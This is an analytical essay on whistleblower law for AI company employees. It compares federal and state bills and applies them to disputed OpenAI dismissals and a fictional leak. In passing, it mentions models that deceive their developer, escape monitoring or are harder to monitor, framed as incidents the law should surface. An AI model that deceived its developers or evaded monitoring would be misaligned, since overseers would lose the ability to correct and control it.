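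The companies reasonably worry about reports to Congress, because S. 1792 imposes no duty of confidentiality on the 535 voting members and few of their offices are equipped to store a frontier developer's secrets. Still, OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* considers the bill better than California's law because it protects more people and a wider range of reports while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests.

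An employee could also lose protection if her evidence includes a trade secret. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. Federal law grants immunity for disclosing a trade secret to the government only when the disclosure concerns a suspected violation of law, and the bill does not extend that immunity. If an employee reports a danger that involves no violation, and her evidence includes a training method, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. A court might reject that argument, since it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. One sentence extending the immunity to everything the bill covers would remove the doubt.

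### From the Labor Department to court

Under S. 1792, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill adopts the procedure of the aviation whistleblower statute, which John Barnett used against Boeing. As under California's section 1102.5, the burden of proof would shift to the company once the employee shows that her report contributed to the retaliation.

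The aviation statute gives workers 90 days to file a complaint. S. 1792 sets much longer limits for a lawsuit, generally six years from the retaliation or three from learning the key facts, and never more than ten. But employees must file a complaint before going to court, so those who miss the 90-day deadline may be unable to sue even if the longer limits have not expired.

Gitau and colleagues regret that the bill does not provide for an injunction to keep a whistleblower in her job during the case. The aviation procedure partly fills this gap. If investigators find reasonable cause to believe the worker, the department can order the company to take her back while the company contests the finding. Investigators are supposed to make a finding within 60 days, but Barnett waited nearly four years for one.

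S. 1792 allows an employee to sue in federal district court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days and she has not caused the delay in bad faith. Either side is entitled to a jury trial.

At the current pace of AI progress, 180 days is a long time. It is about 5.9 months, and METR estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The growth during the wait is

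2^(5.9 / 3.6) ≈ 3.1.

If the best model could complete ten-hour tasks on the day the employee filed her complaint, its successor could complete 31-hour tasks by the day she was allowed to sue. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, the figure would be about 18 hours. If a judgment came a year after she sued and the faster trend continued, task length would have grown about thirtyfold since her complaint.

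An employee's compensation is delayed while the Labor Department decides whether her employer treated her fairly. She can still write to a senator on the day she finds the danger, and the senator can act the next morning. Nothing in the bill makes officials wait for the department's decision.

The delay can still deter her from writing to the senator, because she could face at least six months without a salary and then a lawsuit against a company with far more money. Someone on an H-1B visa, which many AI researchers hold, generally has no more than 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, so she might have to leave four months before she could sue. Gitau and colleagues propose that a foreign whistleblower who credibly shows retaliation should be able to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending.

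Dismissal also cuts the employee off from new information. If officials ask her three months later whether the company has fixed the problem, she won't know, and the company may have replaced the model she warned about with one she has never seen. A quick order putting her back in her job would therefore protect the public as well as her income.

### Three gaps in the federal proposals

Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 the strongest proposal so far but identify three gaps in it and in the related federal proposals.

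The first concerns contracts. S. 1792 would prevent a company from using a confidentiality agreement or forced arbitration to take away an employee's rights, but the company could still write an agreement that appears to forbid reporting, and an employee who believed it would stay silent. The SEC's rule 21F-17, on which the complaint against OpenAI relied, forbids such agreements. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would have applied to OpenAI's exit papers if employees could reasonably have understood them to forbid reporting to the authorities.

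The second gap is people whom the AI company doesn't pay. S. 1792's text already includes contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues write that the defence-bill version of the proposal extends protection to them. S. 1792 would protect a researcher at an evaluation organisation such as METR from retaliation by her employer, but apparently not by the AI company whose model she tests. That company could end her access, and perhaps her employer's. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

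Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that Congress should settle this in the text. Senators Chuck Grassley and Patrick Leahy complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many of them because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the law that year to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also protected employees of a public company's contractors. Both changes came too late to help people who reported fraud in the law's first years.

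The third gap is equity. S. 1792 never mentions shares, although it forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could include shutting a former employee out of a share sale, and it allows "any other appropriate remedy". Gitau and colleagues cite a California court that held that stock options are not wages. They also cite self-reported data putting the median total pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court left out the equity, an engineer on that pay who spent a year out of work would receive about $557,000 in double back pay, which would only replace what she had lost that year. It would not cover shares she had already earned and then forfeited. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that expressly defines equity clawbacks as retaliation.

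Gitau and colleagues would also require a company that punished an employee within 90 days of a report to prove that it had another reason, as California already does in some cases. Companies that retaliated could be fined up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Managers who knowingly took part could go to prison, for up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a danger to the public. The fine seems well judged, because one employee's back pay is trivial to such a company. The prison terms would be harder to justify, because they might make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever reported a concern and would give companies a strong reason to fight the bill.

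S. 1792 offers no rewards either. Luskin explains that Congress usually creates them when it sets standards for a whole industry, and it has not set such standards for AI.

In the letter's terms, S. 1792 would go further than SB 53 on reports to the authorities but less far on anonymity, because it requires no internal process and sets up no expert body. It doesn't protect disclosures to the public, and companies could still forbid public criticism that isn't part of a protected report. Gitau and colleagues would also protect employees who go public after official channels have failed, when those channels are likely to be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Their proposal is close to the European rule but excludes classified information.

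### The defence-bill amendment

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so an amendment included in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill waiting in committee.

By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defense authorization bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The whistleblower amendment had been filed, but no vote to adopt it was publicly known by early December, so it was uncertain whether the final bill would contain it.

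### The Great American AI Act and the states

Rep. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, section 113 would forbid AI companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. The remedies resemble those in S. 1792, including double back pay. But because the protection depends on a violation, the draft would bring back the gap that S. 1792 was meant to close, even though Obernolte is a sponsor of both.

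The rest of the draft would narrow that gap by creating more federal duties whose violation employees could report. Large developers would have to follow a published safety framework and admit licensed auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that they would also have to report critical safety incidents even if nobody had been hurt. An employee who learned that her company had hidden a near miss could then report it as a violation, which she often cannot do in California.

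Section 121 would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois most. New York's section 740 should stay in force because it applies to every industry. SB 53's whistleblower sections are harder to classify because they regulate how a company treats its employees rather than how it builds models, but apply only to frontier developers. If a court held that the federal law displaced them, a safety researcher in California who reported a legal but catastrophic danger would lose her protection, and section 113 would not replace it.

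The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as raising leading state whistleblower laws "to nationwide standards". That description is true for a product engineer in Texas who has seen her company break federal AI law, but misleading for the researcher in California. The draft also omits the notice of rights and the anonymous internal process that California and Illinois require.

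In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan write that the risks of AI do not stop at state lines. That is a good argument for national rules, and an employee's protection also shouldn't depend on which of her company's offices she works in. But a national minimum would solve that problem without removing stronger state laws. Federal whistleblower laws have long existed alongside state ones, and a company can comply with both by not punishing the employee. The case for a single standard is stronger for audits and incident reports, where different deadlines and forms impose costs.

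Many members of Congress distrust any suspension of state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Roll Call (2026) reported that the narrower three-year version had also drawn significant pushback. In December 2025 a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to Congress to support S. 1792 and oppose federal preemption, in which federal laws displace state ones. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, noted that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass, partly because some in the industry also opposed it.

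The sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises audits, incident reports and a uniform national standard, but does not mention whistleblowers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if it causes no injury, and, like SB 53, includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Those definitions would give officials more information without an employee risking her job, but an employee would still be needed when a company decided not to report.

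The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and no committee vote since then is publicly known. In August, Kelley reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

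None of these federal proposals was known to have become law by early December 2026. The Congress that received them ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Supporters of S. 1792 would then have to reintroduce it, unless its protections become law first as part of the defence bill.

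## Four cases tested against the law

In three disputes at OpenAI, someone raised concerns about safety or security and later lost their job, and the company gives a different reason for the dismissal. These disputes and the fictional leak in *AI 2027* show which details decide whether a whistleblower law applies. Part of the test is hypothetical, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and Congress has not passed S. 1792. No court has settled the facts of the OpenAI disputes.

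| Case | Would SB 53 protect the person? | Would S. 1792? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three safety researchers, October 2026 | Not for talking to outside evaluators, but possibly for concerns raised inside the company | The same | Who received the information |
| Safety executive, January 2026 | Probably not | Possibly | The kind of danger, then the company's motive |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Doubtful | Probably, for his memo to the board | Whether weak security is enough by itself |
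| Newspaper leak in *AI 2027* | No | No | Who received the information |

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

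Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, and that Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said in a statement that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had reported in September that the model was harder to monitor.

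Each of them also described the reason OpenAI had given:

- Korbak says the company told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working on a commitment between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to human monitoring. He says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, board members and executives supported his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
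- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI answered the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. In the statement, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company denied that it dismisses anyone for raising concerns and praised the three for their "willingness to speak up". A spokesperson had told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI has not said which rule each person broke or what information was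 involved.

The main disagreement is about permission. Korbak says openly that he talked to METR, and Wang says openly that she opened the email. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the information it wants to protect, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. But while the company withholds the details, outsiders cannot tell a serious breach from a pretext.

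The timing is suggestive but weak evidence. All three had posted on X in September about safety concerns or in favour of pacing AI development. But OpenAI itself had endorsed a public statement on pacing in July, so such opinions were hardly forbidden.

Koch and his two co-writers think OpenAI contradicted itself. On 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI did contradict itself if it dismissed Korbak for giving METR what the company had agreed to provide. But a company can promise access to evaluators without letting each employee decide what the evaluators see.

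The researchers asked OpenAI to bring outside auditors into the company permanently, keep its models open to monitoring and let safety staff speak freely with outside experts. According to an internal memo, OpenAI agreed, and the company said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. The researchers still feared that their dismissals would become a reason to end METR's work or restrict its access.

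*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 31 October twenty House Democrats sent Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight existed. The letter does not oblige the company to do either. As of early December, there is no publicly known lawsuit by the researchers or change in OpenAI's rules on contact with evaluators.

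### Whether an employee may report to METR

If Korbak worked in California, he was probably a covered employee under SB 53, because his job included investigating a serious safety incident. But the law protects reports only to certain government authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. METR is a private nonprofit, so SB 53 would not have protected his conversation with it, even if he had warned of an imminent catastrophe.

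S. 1792 has a longer list of recipients, but evaluators are not on it. Korbak's lawyers could argue that METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate, counted as someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem. A court might well reject this, since the public value of METR's findings came largely from its independence from OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues' proposal to cover people with access to a non-public system would not settle the matter either, because protecting evaluators who report a danger doesn't help an employee who reports one to an evaluator.

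There are good reasons to be cautious about adding evaluators to the list. A regulator can have legal duties to protect secrets and proper facilities for storing them. "AI safety organisation" has no legal definition, so an employee could send a training method to a newly founded, sympathetic group. A narrower rule would protect reports to an evaluator that the company had engaged, on the subject it had asked the evaluator to examine. That would probably cover Korbak if his account is accurate, but it might not cover Balesni's conversations with other organisations.

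An employee doesn't need a whistleblower law to talk to METR while the company allows it, but the limits of that permission can be unclear. Suppose METR asks for the logs of ten agent runs, but its agreement with the company covers only six. A manager tells the employee to give METR whatever it needs, and the employee sends all ten. The company could later call this cooperation or mishandling, with some basis for either. A written list of what the evaluator may see, with the name of someone who can approve additions, would protect both the employee and the company's secrets.

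### Whether routine safety work counts as a report

Safety researchers discuss dangers every day as part of their job, and it isn't obvious that each conversation is a protected disclosure. American courts once denied protection to many reports that civil servants made as part of their normal duties. Congress reversed this in 2012, although employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing still face an extra test. California's section 1102.5 applies even when disclosing the information is part of the employee's job.

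SB 53's new sections do not repeat that phrase, but a court should still hesitate to exclude reports made as part of routine work. The sections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so excluding the reports they make in that job would leave almost nothing protected.

The information must still reveal a danger or violation that the law covers. An answer to METR's technical question about how the agents communicated might be useful without revealing either. Balesni's work on a commitment between companies seems closer to negotiation than to a warning, and opening an executive's email is not a report.

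The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had raised a specific danger with a manager before the company dismissed them. For example, Balesni might have told an executive that a planned model could escape monitoring and cause a disaster. SB 53 could protect that conversation even if he later discussed the same problem with an outside group, though it would not protect the later discussion. A court would have to decide whether the conversation with the executive contributed to his dismissal. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI has published anything that clearly shows whether any of the three made such a report. Their September posts would not qualify, because SB 53 does not protect statements to the public.

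### The executive who objected to a product launch

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting for sexual content. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and cited "sexual discrimination against a male employee" as the reason. She denies discriminating against anyone.

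SB 53 probably would not protect her objection. Sexual content could seriously harm children, but that harm falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. She may also have objected before the law took effect on 1 January. Section 1102.5 could cover her if she told a manager that the launch would break a law and had reasonable cause to believe it.

S. 1792 would give her a better chance because it has no list of permitted causes. She would still need to point to a substantial and specific danger and to the company's failure to respond properly. A test showing that children could easily get past the age check would help her much more than a general objection to sexual chatbots, which a court could treat as a disagreement about policy.

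### Proving retaliation when motives are mixed

If the executive's objection did qualify, this could be what lawyers call a mixed-motive case, because OpenAI might have believed the discrimination complaint and also wanted to be rid of a critic. Both SB 53 and S. 1792 deal with such cases in two steps.

First, the employee must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The report doesn't have to be the main reason, and she doesn't have to prove that the company's stated reason is false. California's Supreme Court confirmed this for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US Supreme Court held that a whistleblower doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. So the executive could succeed at this step even if OpenAI sincerely believed she had discriminated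 against a colleague.

The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it would have. That would be enough in an ordinary civil dispute, where a party has to show only that something is more likely than not. Here the company would probably lose, because although courts do not attach a percentage to "clear and convincing", it requires a good deal more than 60 per cent.

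The most useful evidence would be dates. The company's explanation becomes more plausible if the male employee complained before the executive objected to the launch, and less plausible if OpenAI began looking for complaints about her after she objected. A court would also want to know whether the people who dismissed her knew about her objections, and what happened to others accused of similar conduct. If OpenAI had given other managers only a warning for the same conduct, it would struggle to show that it would have dismissed her even if she had not objected.

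Most of this evidence is in the company's files, which an employee usually cannot demand until she has begun a legal case. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove the executive's dismissal was retaliation, and that this warns everyone still at the company. They are right that her coworkers cannot prove it from what they can see, but the law would require less of her than they suggest. She would not have to prove that retaliation was the company's true or only reason.

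The second step protects coworkers as well as the employer. A man who reports discrimination is entitled to have his complaint taken seriously, and the law protects him from retaliation too. If an executive could prevent any discipline by objecting to a product, her protection would harm her colleagues. The laws avoid this by letting a company discipline her for real misconduct if it can show that it would have done so without her objection.

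### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on superalignment, OpenAI's project to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he gave his account in a podcast interview, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*.

Aschenbrenner says he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign states from stealing its models or its most important research secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to board members. He says the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

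The company's official reason for dismissing him was that he had shared a different document with outside researchers, about safety and security measures that future AI would require. He says he had checked it for sensitive information and that asking outsiders for feedback was normal. He also says the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

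OpenAI disputes this. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure and the company disagreed with how he described its security. No public record shows what OpenAI told him, or whether the shared document contained anything the company had good reason to protect.

SB 53 did not exist at the time, and he might have had trouble using it if it had. He was an alignment researcher, not a security engineer, so he might not have been a covered employee. He would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that weak security posed a catastrophic danger. That would have been hard to show in 2023, when a stolen model was much less likely to provide expert help with a biological weapon or conduct a major cyberattack by itself. The same memo about a 2026 model would have a much better chance of meeting that standard.

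OpenAI might also have disputed whether the recipient qualified under SB 53, which protects reports to a person with authority over the employee. The board has authority over everyone at the company, but OpenAI could argue that an individual director has none. That argument seems weak, since the executives responsible for security answer to the board.

S. 1792 would fit Aschenbrenner's case far better. If his description of the memo is accurate, he reported a security lapse of the kind the bill covers, and he would not have to show a catastrophic danger. Board members would probably count as people at the company with authority to deal with the problem.

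The bill would not protect him for sending the other document to outside researchers, so OpenAI would cite that as its reason for dismissing him. The two-step test could then decide the case. If a court believed his account of what the company told him, it would find that the memo contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed him for the document alone. If the court believed OpenAI, he would lose at the first step.

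Korbak's dispute also depends partly on a conversation that only the company and the employee can describe. Congress could require AI companies to give dismissed employees a written reason, without requiring the companies to publish it. A court could then compare that reason with the evidence, and the company could not easily change it later.

### The leak to a newspaper

The whistleblower in *AI 2027* gives The New York Times an internal memo about Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system. SB 53, section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and S. 1792 do not protect disclosures to the press. The Whistleblower Protection Act does, but it covers only civil servants. OpenBrain could therefore dismiss the whistleblower and probably sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

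The newspaper would be much safer than its source. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) the Supreme Court held that the media could publish an illegally made recording because it concerned a public matter and they had played no part in making it, but that protection would not get the source their job back.

Europe's Whistleblower Directive is more generous, but this employee would still struggle to use it. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that OpenBrain was breaching the AI Act. Unless they had already waited for the authorities to act, they would also have to fit one of the directive's exceptions, such as the one for a manifest danger, but the safety team's evidence was only circumstantial. The scenario's defence contract adds to the difficulty because the directive does not override national rules on classified information. An American employee who leaked a classified memo could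 also face prosecution.

If the memo was not classified, S. 1792 would let the employee take it to a member of Congress, who could make it public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that he was immune for doing so. However, the member might publish more than the employee intended, or nothing at all.

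Lawmakers have a good reason to treat the press differently from a regulator, because an official can investigate a mistaken warning privately, while a newspaper can't take back what it has printed. In *AI 2027*, however, a few dozen officials already know about the company's secret models, and the public learns of the danger only from the leak. If the officials who receive confidential reports prefer secrecy, a law that protects only those reports gives an employee no safe way to respond.

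### Security rules that can hide retaliation

Companies' best argument for dismissing people who share secrets is that they need enforceable rules to protect valuable research. Aschenbrenner's own memo supports this. If foreign spies are trying to steal a company's research, the company should worry a great deal about documents being shared outside it. A spy can pretend to have safety concerns, and a sincere researcher can send a file to someone whose computer is easy to hack. If an employer had to prove bad motives before punishing anyone, it could do little about either. OpenAI made a version of this argument about the 2026 dismissals, saying that its work required "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

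But strict rules can hide retaliation when a company enforces them selectively. Safety researchers often exchange drafts and test results with outsiders, so many of them may break a broad rule at some point. Managers can then ignore most breaches and punish only the people who annoy them. This is hard to detect because the company can refuse to describe a breach by saying the details are confidential. Koch and his co-writers argue that a company that polices itself "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Nolan (2026) similarly observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

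Comparing the people a company dismisses with those it keeps can help to tell enforcement from retaliation. To take invented numbers, suppose 60 researchers have sent material to outsiders without written approval, and ten of them have criticised the company. If the company chose three of the 60 at random to dismiss, the chance that all three would be critics is

(10/60) × (9/59) × (8/58) ≈ 0.0035,

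or about 1 in 285. A court would have reason to doubt that the company had ignored their criticism. But this would not prove retaliation, because the critics might also be the people who shared the most material or the most sensitive. A dismissed researcher could not do the calculation anyway, since only the company would know about the other 57.

A judge can examine confidential evidence without making it public, so trade secrets don't prevent a fair trial. But trials are slow, and colleagues must decide much sooner whether it is safe to raise a concern. A company could let an independent reviewer read the investigation file within a few weeks. The reviewer could say publicly whether the employee had broken a clear rule and whether the company had treated others the same way, without revealing what the employee had shared.

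When Bot Mutiny reported on OpenAI's October dismissals, it had found no such outside review of either side's account. OpenAI could ask one of the assessors it is bringing in to do the review, although people might doubt a reviewer the company pays. METR knows the Hugging Face investigation better than most outsiders, but it could not fairly judge a dispute about its own conversations with Korbak.
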